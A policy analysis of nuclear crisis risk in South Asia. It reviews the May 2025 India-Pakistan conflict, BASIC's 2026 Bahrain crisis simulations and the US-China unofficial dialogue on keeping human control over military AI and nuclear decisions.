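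A senior Pakistani military official warned at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, that AI was leaving people too little time to make decisions in battle. Participants in Manama had the same worry. But The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that Dutch and Chinese officials said the same, so there is no reason to trace the Pakistani official's warning to an India-Pakistan meeting.

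A year after Istanbul, analysts were still recommending much the same measures. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (APLN, March 2026), Sahar Khan asks both governments to reaffirm human control over nuclear launches and refrain from cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command. She also proposes a dedicated channel for drone incidents.

Her most useful addition is a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defences. During an ambiguous alert, operators would need a second confirmation before the system could engage more kinds of target. Each military could adopt the rule on its own and keep the details secret, as with a fail-safe review. The rule also applies to automated systems already in service, while a pledge on nuclear launch rules out something neither country is known to be planning.

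The BASIC proposals also came out at a bad time, in April 2025, just weeks before India and Pakistan went to war. BASIC next brought Indians and Pakistanis together in Bahrain in February 2026, to play out a nuclear crisis (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026, *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*).

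## Crisis simulations and the lessons drawn from the May 2025 conflict

BASIC interviewed Indians and Pakistanis about the May 2025 conflict between their countries. It also organised meetings in Bahrain in February 2026, nine months after the conflict, where Indians and Pakistanis acted out a crisis set in 2028. It helps to consider the two studies together, because the main doubt about any simulation is how closely it resembles a real crisis.

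### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in an attack on tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility but later withdrew the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it and offered to take part in a joint investigation, which India refused. Within two days India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, Pakistan had stopped trade and closed its airspace to Indian aircraft, and each had expelled some of the other's diplomats.

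*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) dates Operation Sindoor to the early hours of 7 May, when India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft. On 8 May India struck Pakistani air-defence radars. Early on 10 May it fired missiles at 11 Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked several Indian bases with missiles and drones.

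The fighting killed around 70 soldiers and civilians, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025), and India and Pakistan fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons. They also fought their first aerial battle with drones (CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan*). Both sides sent swarms of drones to probe and overwhelm the other's air defences. But Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* points out that older kinds of fighting, along the Line of Control in Kashmir, caused many of the casualties.

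False information spread quickly. Fabricated videos and audio clips portrayed Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. Interviewees from both countries told McClafferty that they struggled to tell which of the many contradictory reports were authentic. She considers this a serious danger, but doesn't attribute any particular strike to fabricated material.

The United States became more involved diplomatically during the fighting. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next evening he phoned Prime Minister Modi, after American intelligence suggested that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile. On the morning of 10 May there were reports that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister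 denied them a few hours later.

That morning the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief. Pakistan's military operations chief (DGMO) tried to reach his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting. The two DGMOs talked in the early afternoon. In a second call, at 3:30 p.m. Indian time, they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. President Trump announced the ceasefire before India did and credited American mediation.

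| Point | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pahalgam attack | Terrorism sponsored by Pakistan | A "false flag" operation, used to justify Indian strikes |
| Start of the crisis | The attack of 22 April | The Indian strikes of 7 May |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan attacked Indian military sites | Pakistan held back |
| Ceasefire | A bilateral agreement that Pakistan requested | The result of American and other diplomacy |
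| Lesson | India can use conventional force despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons | Deterrence held, and India has no such freedom |

McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers, concludes that India and Pakistan both thought they could control the escalation and so took greater conventional risks. Each then told its public that it had succeeded. These claims made the ceasefire easier to accept, but leaders may feel obliged to match their claimed victory next time. One interviewee said the next confrontation "will not start from zero". BASIC's *Restraint at Risk* similarly argues that each crisis since 2019 has raised the level of military action.

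India's strike on the Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear command, is the clearest example of an event the two countries could interpret differently. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India did not intend it as an attack on nuclear facilities, though one said its location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani leaders could have seen it as preparation for destroying the people and systems needed to order a nuclear reply. The 1988 agreement not to attack nuclear installations held throughout the fighting, but it does not protect air bases that may house nuclear-capable aircraft.

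### How a simulation works

In a crisis simulation, organisers write a scenario and divide the participants into teams that act as governments. Each team chooses its moves, referees decide what the moves achieve, and the teams respond to the results. The organisers can also introduce events, called injects, such as a hostile headline or a riot. Afterwards the players explain what they meant by each move and how they interpreted the other side's moves.

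Unofficial meetings have used simpler simulations for years. The Stimson Center's *Planning for the Worst* (2019) describes a 2018 workshop in Colombo where participants worked through the effects of four disasters, including an accident with a nuclear weapon and a limited nuclear exchange. Such an exercise teaches people what a nuclear explosion would do, but a game with opposing teams is better for finding out how a crisis might lead to one.

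In Bahrain, Wheeler and colleagues used two invented countries, Yellow and Purple, which closely resembled India and Pakistan. Each team had eight roles: a head of government, a defence minister, a military operations chief, a foreign minister with two diplomats, and two ministers for intelligence and broadcasting. Each game lasted four rounds, and a team could take up to six diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions per round. The operations chiefs had a telephone hotline, modelled on the real one between India's and Pakistan's Directors General of Military Operations. Diplomats could approach other countries, which BASIC's staff played. BASIC did not tell the players which round would be the last, so that nobody would save a reckless move for the end.

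The invented countries were meant to stop players from repeating national positions. A retired Pakistani general can't easily tell a room of Indians when Pakistan would move its short-range nuclear weapons forward. As a minister of Purple, he can order such a move and defend the decision, and nobody can quote him on Pakistani doctrine. A team can also launch a cyberattack on a power grid without any player admitting that their real country has the means.

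Earlier dialogues had left India's doctrine of threatening massive retaliation out of their main proposals. But in one of the Bahrain games, Yellow made the same threat to Purple over the hotline, and both teams had to decide what to do about it.

### The two games in Bahrain

The scenario began on 27 August 2028 with an explosion in Yellow's capital that killed many civilians. Yellow's intelligence suspected Purple but was unsure, while Purple's found no sign of state involvement. Two weeks later Yellow bombed what it called a terrorist training compound in Purple. BASIC had scripted all of this, including Yellow's air strike, which some participants objected to. The players decided what happened next, under pressure from injects (new information introduced during the game) that showed an angry public on both sides.

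Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple in the first game. In the second they swapped, so that each group represented its rival.

| Round | First game | Second game (roles swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple holds its fire but threatens to respond; Yellow offers restraint | Purple strikes a military base; Yellow strikes an air base that hosts nuclear-capable aircraft and launches cyberattacks |
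| 2 | Purple strikes army bases and launches cyberattacks | Purple strikes several bases and Yellow strikes five; each attacks the other's power grid |
| 3 | Yellow strikes a military base and launches cyberattacks | Each bombs the other's oil refineries; Purple has moved tactical nuclear weapons forward; Yellow masses troops at the border |
| 4 | Purple ignores Yellow's hotline call, attacks its command and surveillance networks, and announces plans to convene its nuclear command | Ceasefire |

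Both teams in the first game wanted to strike and then offer peace. Each offer therefore reached the other side just when that side felt it had to hit back. Yellow asked Blue, the stand-in for the United States, to tell Purple that Yellow wanted to de-escalate. Purple refused to take Blue's call because it was about to attack, and its leader said that "when strikes have to happen, phone calls are dead". The game ended with no prospect of a ceasefire.

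The second game escalated faster, though the operations chiefs spoke in every round. By the third round, Purple had also set off a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapon over a Yellow city, and Yellow had begun a campaign of car bombs and targeted killings. Then both teams decided they had done enough to claim victory at home. They agreed to a ceasefire and a joint investigation of terrorism, though some of Yellow's ministers suspected a trick and one wanted "one more hit" first.

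Wheeler and colleagues attribute the ceasefire partly to a change in what the players feared. In the first game they feared the enemy, which made each new strike look necessary. In the second, as the nuclear threshold got close, some players began to fear that neither side still controlled events, which gave the two teams something in common. This explanation is plausible and the players' remarks partly support it, but there are simpler ones too. The second pair of teams used the hotline much more, and a player can accept a ceasefire on behalf of a rival country without any loss of national pride.

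Both games included cyberattacks, but neither included an AI event. The closest equivalent came when the Indians playing Purple falsely told the BBC and Reuters, in the game, that missile submarines belonging to Red, the stand-in for China, had arrived at a Purple port. BASIC's staff published the story, and Yellow's operations chief saw an "imminent risk" of nuclear attack. A convincing AI-generated video of the submarines would probably have had the same effect. The episode is useful evidence about deepfakes, but not about how a team would behave if software were sorting its warnings or suggesting its targets.

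### The escalation cascade

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage. It is inadvertent when a government means to stay within limits but crosses a line that matters to the other side. Accidental escalation starts with a mistake, such as a missile hitting the wrong target. Wheeler and colleagues use the term "escalation cascade" for a crisis in which these types of escalation occur together and reinforce each other. They excluded accidents from the games, so the cascades they observed combined only deliberate and inadvertent escalation.

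The clearest example comes from the second game, in which Purple struck a Yellow base and said over the hotline that it had no interest in escalating further. Yellow, short of time at the end of the round, chose targets that included an air base with nuclear-capable aircraft. It wanted to look determined, and its diplomats told Blue that it was "escalating to de-escalate". According to the observers, Yellow's players never consciously decided to threaten Purple's nuclear forces.

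Purple's defence minister nevertheless called the attack "a counterforce strike by Yellow to degrade our nuclear capabilities". Purple hit back at several bases, including one that housed both nuclear and conventional forces, and moved its tactical nuclear weapons forward. A Yellow minister called this "nuclear adventurism", and Yellow sent its army to the border. Both sides acted deliberately, but Yellow's strike had an effect it didn't intend, and Purple's response alarmed Yellow in turn.

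Nine months after India bombed Nur Khan, the Pakistanis playing Yellow attacked a similar base in the simulation without thinking much about its nuclear role. The Indians playing Purple reacted much as Pakistanis might have in 2025. This suggests that a team's position in a crisis can matter more than its nationality. Pointing this out afterwards might change a participant's mind.

The idea of a cascade is useful in practice because the two kinds of escalation need different responses. A threat may stop an enemy who is deliberately seeking an advantage, but it will make things worse if the enemy is frightened. Yellow's reminder about massive retaliation could have had either effect.

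### What the participants recommended

On the day after the simulation, participants reviewed their decisions and then worked in mixed groups on what might have helped. Wheeler and colleagues turned the results into six recommendations:

- Crisis managers should explain why they consider an action defensive, acknowledge that the other side may see it differently, and offer reassurance. A checklist could remind them.
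- The two countries should add hotlines between leaders, national security advisers, navies and air forces, and use them in quiet times as well.
- Governments and media should avoid inflammatory claims, support independent fact-checking and agree not to spread deepfakes.
- Experts and retired officials should reconstruct past crises together, to reach a shared account of what went wrong and what helped.
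- Unofficial dialogues should include younger experts, and could produce a common lexicon of strategic terms.
- Governments should update their nuclear agreements, ban cyberattacks on nuclear command, agree on rules for incidents at sea and restore the Indus Waters Treaty.

Much of this had already come up in earlier dialogues. The air force and navy hotlines are among the better additions, since much of the fighting now involves drones and missiles and the DGMOs are army officers. The checklist would take little effort to adopt, and either government could do so alone. Neither government is known to have adopted any of the six measures.

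The recommendations leave out the most obvious lesson of the second game, in which an attack on an air base with nuclear-capable aircraft did the most damage. Extending the 1988 agreement to nuclear command would still leave such bases open to attack. A ban on attacking them would be hard to negotiate because it would also protect the ordinary fighter aircraft there. The two sides could at least discuss which bases to treat differently, though naming them would reveal something about where nuclear forces are.

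BASIC had earlier combined a simulation with policy discussion at a track 1.5 meeting in Hanoi in March 2023, described in *Exploring Nuclear Risk Reduction Pathways in Southern Asia through Nuclear Responsibilities* (Spilman, Cervasio and Repussard, 2023). Experts and officials from eight countries took part, including India, Pakistan and the United States but not China. The main proposal was a permanent secretariat where Indian and Pakistani officials, and perhaps Chinese ones, would discuss military movements and try to head off crises. Participants also suggested extending the 1988 agreement to China and making a film about nuclear war in the region.

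Spilman and colleagues did not publish the scenario or the moves, so outsiders cannot check whether the proposals came from the game or participants arrived with them. The 2026 study is much better in this respect. Some of the same ideas, such as advance notice of cruise missile tests, appear in both. BASIC regards such overlap as validation, but it is weak confirmation because the same organisation ran both meetings and wrote up the results.

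### What two games can show

In the BASIC game, experienced Indians and Pakistanis came close to the nuclear threshold in four rounds, each convinced that they were acting with restraint. The result shows that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. BASIC set up the scenario to study escalation, started it with an air strike, added public anger and prevented the United States from stepping in, so some kind of escalation was expected.

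The May 2025 conflict went differently from the games. The Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling in it than in many earlier crises, whereas in Bahrain, Purple announced plans to convene its nuclear command in the first game and moved tactical nuclear weapons forward in the second. American involvement may explain the difference, in which case the games are a fair warning about a crisis in which the United States stays out. Or players may be bolder in a game than they would be in a real crisis. Participants in a webinar that BASIC (2026) held that August asked whether players would be as tough with real careers and lives at risk. They might be more cautious, although real leaders also face voters who want revenge.

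Wheeler and colleagues see parallels between the games and McClafferty's interviews, especially each side's belief that it was acting defensively and the other was not. The parallels are encouraging, but both studies used the same theories to look for these biases, so an independent team reading the same transcripts might emphasise something else.

The two games are even harder to compare. Wheeler and colleagues had hoped that playing the rival would create empathy, but found that players instead acted out their worst assumptions about it. Consistent with this, Pakistanis playing Yellow ordered car bombs, and Indians playing Purple deployed tactical nuclear weapons. These moves are good evidence of what each group believes about the other, but weak evidence that swapping roles speeds up escalation, because a single aggressive player could have had the same effect.

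Repeating the simulation would help most. BASIC ran it online with younger Indian and Pakistani experts and reports that it escalated in much the same way. A stronger test would run one scenario many times with different players and change one thing at a time, such as whether the United States answers the phone or whether the first air strike happens. Some teams should include both Indians and Pakistanis. The organisers could also allow accidents, which are among people's greatest fears about automated systems.

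Serving officials would bring knowledge of current procedures that retired players lack, and they might apply the experience directly in their jobs. Dawn's *South Asian leaders understand nuclear war risks* describes a report's recommendation that the United States use such games to prepare its own policymakers for South Asian crises. But an Indian officer who still had access to war plans would have good reason to play misleadingly in front of Pakistanis. Officials may be more useful in the discussion afterwards, where they can hear how the other side interpreted a move without revealing what they would do.

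Organisers could study military AI by giving some teams an AI adviser that is usually right but occasionally wrong, and the others only human staff. If the teams with the AI adviser attacked sooner or checked ambiguous warnings less often than the others, Indians and Pakistanis would have a specific result to discuss.

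## What the US-China unofficial dialogue on military AI has achieved

American and Chinese experts have used games to study how a mistake by a military AI system could escalate a war. The games are part of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. The dialogue is the nearest comparison for South Asia, because its members agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi said the same in November 2024. It probably helped bring about the presidents' statement, but no official who worked on the statement is known to have said so.

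### How the dialogue works

In July 2019 Tsinghua held a session on AI governance at an international security conference. Afterwards Brookings staff asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister about starting a dialogue, and the first round took place three months later. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, recounted this at an online event in January 2025. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is the best public account of how the dialogue works.

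The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

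Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation by early 2025, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. Other members are experts in the technology or in running simulations. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, now heads an AI industry safety body. Jacquelyn Schneider designs war games at the Hoover Institution, and Lu Chuanying is a Chinese cybersecurity specialist. Xiao said that nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States had contributed, though not all attended every round.

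The group published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thought made it easier to build trust. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood a topic. Meserole found the memos on AI failures the most valuable. If American planners believe that China doesn't understand these failures and will rush its systems into service, they have a reason to cut corners too. A Chinese memo that describes the same failures weakens that reason.

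Schneider's scenarios began as simple hypothetical cases, and even the first set included AI and nuclear use. They later became games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, to keep attention on a danger both countries wanted to avoid. BASIC's games in Bahrain instead put Indians and Pakistanis on opposing teams. Opposing teams are better for finding out how each side misreads the other, but mixed teams are probably better for producing proposals.

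The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between the scenarios revealed what each country feared most. Lu came away thinking that AI gives commanders good information quickly but adds uncertainty that can lead to escalation. Lu recalled that almost everyone in the games kept insisting that a human stay in the loop.

The best-known product is a glossary of AI terms. The teams had found early on that they lacked common definitions, and were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states published in 2022 after ten years of work. The AI glossary is two parallel ones, although China Daily describes it as "shared". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions, and Tsinghua publishes the Chinese ones separately. The first part came out in August 2024, and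 Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Progress has been slow. At the Munich round in February 2025, the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk but defined only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Parallel definitions let readers see where the two sides differ, though they are less impressive than an agreed text. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the glossary, said that discussing "meaningful human control" was a way to find out how each country's technology and security culture shaped its view of AI. India-Pakistan dialogues have recommended a lexicon of nuclear terms since 2003, including in Bahrain in 2026. Two parallel lists would be a good start because they would not require either group to accept the other's wording or either government to give its approval.

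Members of both delegations have also written joint publications, such as Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human control. They made less progress on confidence-building measures. Xiao blamed falling trust and competition over technology, and said new sanctions made the meetings harder. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

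### Whether it led to the statement of November 2024

The unofficial and official steps overlapped:

| Date | Unofficial dialogue | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round | |
| 2022 | | The US promises to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams want human control over nuclear use | |
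| May 2024 | | Officials hold their first AI talks, in Geneva |
| August 2024 | First part of the glossary | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use |

The dialogue could have influenced the presidents' agreement, because the two teams' own agreement was public seven months before the presidents met in Lima. But the United States had already adopted the principle. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review always to keep a human in the loop (CNAS 2024), and the administration repeated this around the time of an October 2024 memorandum on AI, as Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The remaining question is why China agreed to state the principle jointly with the United States.

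Both teams had good access to their governments. Kahl had recently held one of the most senior posts in the Pentagon, and a former vice foreign minister was involved on the Chinese side from the beginning. At least one of the governments very likely heard what the teams agreed, though there is no public record of who received it or when.

The dialogue's wording is fairly close to that of the presidents' later agreement. The teams agreed that humans must control, and answer for, "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both versions are narrower than the American policy, which also keeps a human in the loop for the steps that inform the decision. This similarity is slight evidence that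 the dialogue influenced the agreement. But officials looking for wording China would accept could easily have reached the same narrow version themselves, and there are few ways to word the principle.

There is no official testimony that the unofficial dialogue led to the agreement. The readout credits "a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" between the governments, along with their support for each other's UN resolutions. Asked how China's position had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters to ask Beijing. Referring to the summit held at Woodside a year earlier, he added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

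People connected with the dialogue are less cautious. At the January 2025 event, Kahl said they were "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed a principle from the track-2 discussions, though he did not say that the presidents had got it from there. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, credited the glossary with the progress, which seems unlikely because the principle was public four months before the glossary was. A commentary in China-US Focus says that track 2 laid "an important foundation" for official talks on AI. It is plausible that the dialogue had an influence, but none of these claims comes from the officials who prepared the Lima meeting.

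The official talks don't explain the agreement very well either. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre and takes part in the unofficial dialogue, called the Biden administration's one attempt at AI talks "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If he is right, the readout overstates the talks' contribution. But Hass has a stake in the unofficial dialogue, and ordinary preparation for the summit could have produced the sentence without either the dialogue or the official talks.

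China's conduct that autumn also shows how little an agreement among experts can settle. Chinese experts had accepted human control months earlier, but in September 2024 China declined to endorse the document from the Seoul summit on military AI. A reporter at Sullivan's briefing said this document, too, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Beijing may have objected to something else in the text, or preferred to make the promise directly to an American president. Outside the dialogue, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had also argued for such a commitment, as they recall in War on the Rocks (2026).

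The evidence that the dialogue influenced the statement is moderate, but stronger than the evidence of influence for most India-Pakistan nuclear proposals. The draft agreement on incidents at sea had a clearer route into government, but the governments never adopted it. The most likely contribution of the US-China dialogue was to show Beijing that it could discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Americans without giving anything away.

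It is also unclear how much the statement changed. Sullivan did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and described the agreement as a place to start. The agreement leaves both countries free to use AI in warning and planning. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic, and wants the two countries to break nuclear decisions into steps and agree where the red lines are.

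### The proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, two participants in the dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals side by side in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes the main proposals.

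Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The victim would have minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack.

This rule is narrower than the ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command that Indians and Pakistanis discussed in Istanbul, because a general could still order such an attack. That makes it easier for a military to accept, but it doesn't cover deliberate intrusions into warning networks, which could cause just as much panic as accidental ones. It would also be as hard to verify as the ban.

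Jiang wants an explicit rule that AI may not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both governments could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy. China's very narrow official definition of autonomous weapons shows that the risk is real.

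Agreeing on a definition would be difficult, because American officials would first have to accept stricter wording than their own. The American entry in the glossary, which comes from a primer by two American scholars, requires that operators make informed and conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target and the weapon to act lawfully, and that testing and training keep the weapon under effective control. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion.

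Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a hotline, the first government could explain that the response was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

But China has not always answered American calls. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials refused calls over the existing military crisis line in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She argues that junior officers can't respond until the top leadership has settled on a position, "which may take days if not longer". An exchange between automated systems would be over long before then.

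Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Tsinghua report, would limit such a channel to establishing whether an anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading, and leave the question of blame for later. The two sides would exchange a short standard message giving, for instance, the time, the sector affected and the steps taken to contain the problem. Leaders could authorise officers in advance to send these facts, which would shorten the delay Freeman describes. They would still have to trust those officers to admit a fault during a crisis, and the balloon episode suggests they might not.

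Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Chinese participants know where to take them, because the foreign ministry's arms control department has a formal responsibility for AI. In Washington, responsibility is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others.

### What the governments have agreed since

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a round in November, but it isn't clear whether it took place. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text calls the subject "Super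 Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

The incident channel resembles what Jiang had proposed about two weeks earlier, but that proposal came too late to have much effect on a summit text. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao had also called for better communication about major AI incidents, so the idea was circulating in time. Even so, the evidence of influence is weak, because most people would suggest a hotline first and the announcement doesn't say whether the channel will connect the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports a separate agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications.

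Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (The News International 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). He counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement. China said more generally that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). A week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

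Taken literally, Bessent's remark goes much further than the 2024 statement because it covers every military decision, not only nuclear ones. It would rule out air-defence systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which neither military is likely to give up. A few weeks before the remark, the United States had also voted at the UN against negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The remark is therefore best understood as a political signal. The narrower 2024 statement is still the firmer commitment because both governments agreed to its wording.

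### What South Asia lacks

The US-China dialogue had several advantages that the South Asian ones mostly lack.

| Condition | US-China | India-Pakistan | China-India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official contact | Summits and official AI talks | Missing, apart from hotlines and routine exchanges | Present and growing, but not on nuclear forces |
| Mutual recognition | Present | Present in practice | Missing on China's side |
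| Stable funding | Private foundations since 2019 | Missing | Uncertain |
| Technical experts | Present | Mostly missing | Present in one multi-country dialogue |
| Leaders who want an agreement | Present, at least for short statements | Missing, above all in New Delhi | No sign of it on military AI |

The US-China dialogue suggests that official contact and willing leaders matter more than more funding, though it is only one case. The dialogue had money, experts and mutual recognition from 2019, but the governments made no joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons for five years. That changed after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to have officials discuss AI, and then met again a year later. Hass explains that when two leaders announce a subject and know they will soon meet again, they create an expectation of progress. Their officials then need something to announce, and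 a sentence that experts on both sides have already accepted is useful.

The dialogue does not seem to require trust. David Edelman, another American participant, says it is based on mutual interest because the two governments don't trust each other. That is encouraging for Indians and Pakistanis, who share an interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. Their governments also recognise each other's arsenals in practice, as their agreement not to attack nuclear installations shows.

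India and Pakistan lack the other four conditions. Private foundations could supply two of them without asking either government, by committing to several years of meetings and by paying for computer scientists to attend as well as retired generals. The long commitment would protect a dialogue from the kind of cuts that hit British and American programmes. But there would be no official channel for the results. India says it takes no notice of unofficial meetings, and the two countries have held no known nuclear talks since 2012. Participants in Istanbul discussed a South Asian version of the Biden-Xi statement, but leaders had no upcoming summit at which to use it.

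Official relations between China and India are improving, and experts from both countries have already worked on the INHR dialogue's paper on testing military AI. Such work may be easier to turn into an agreement than most nuclear proposals. Perry World House points out that standards and testing practices are already partly public because much AI comes from private companies, so governments could refer to them without revealing secrets.

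China does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, and there is no sign that either country's leader wants an agreement on military AI. Xi made the nuclear promise with the leader of another recognised nuclear-weapon state, and a joint promise with India would raise the question of India's status again. Sun proposes extending the principle to other nuclear powers, "such as the U.K., France, and Russia", and doesn't mention India or Pakistan. But Sun also suggests that China and the United States promote it at the UN, where India could support the same text without China having to recognise its arsenal.
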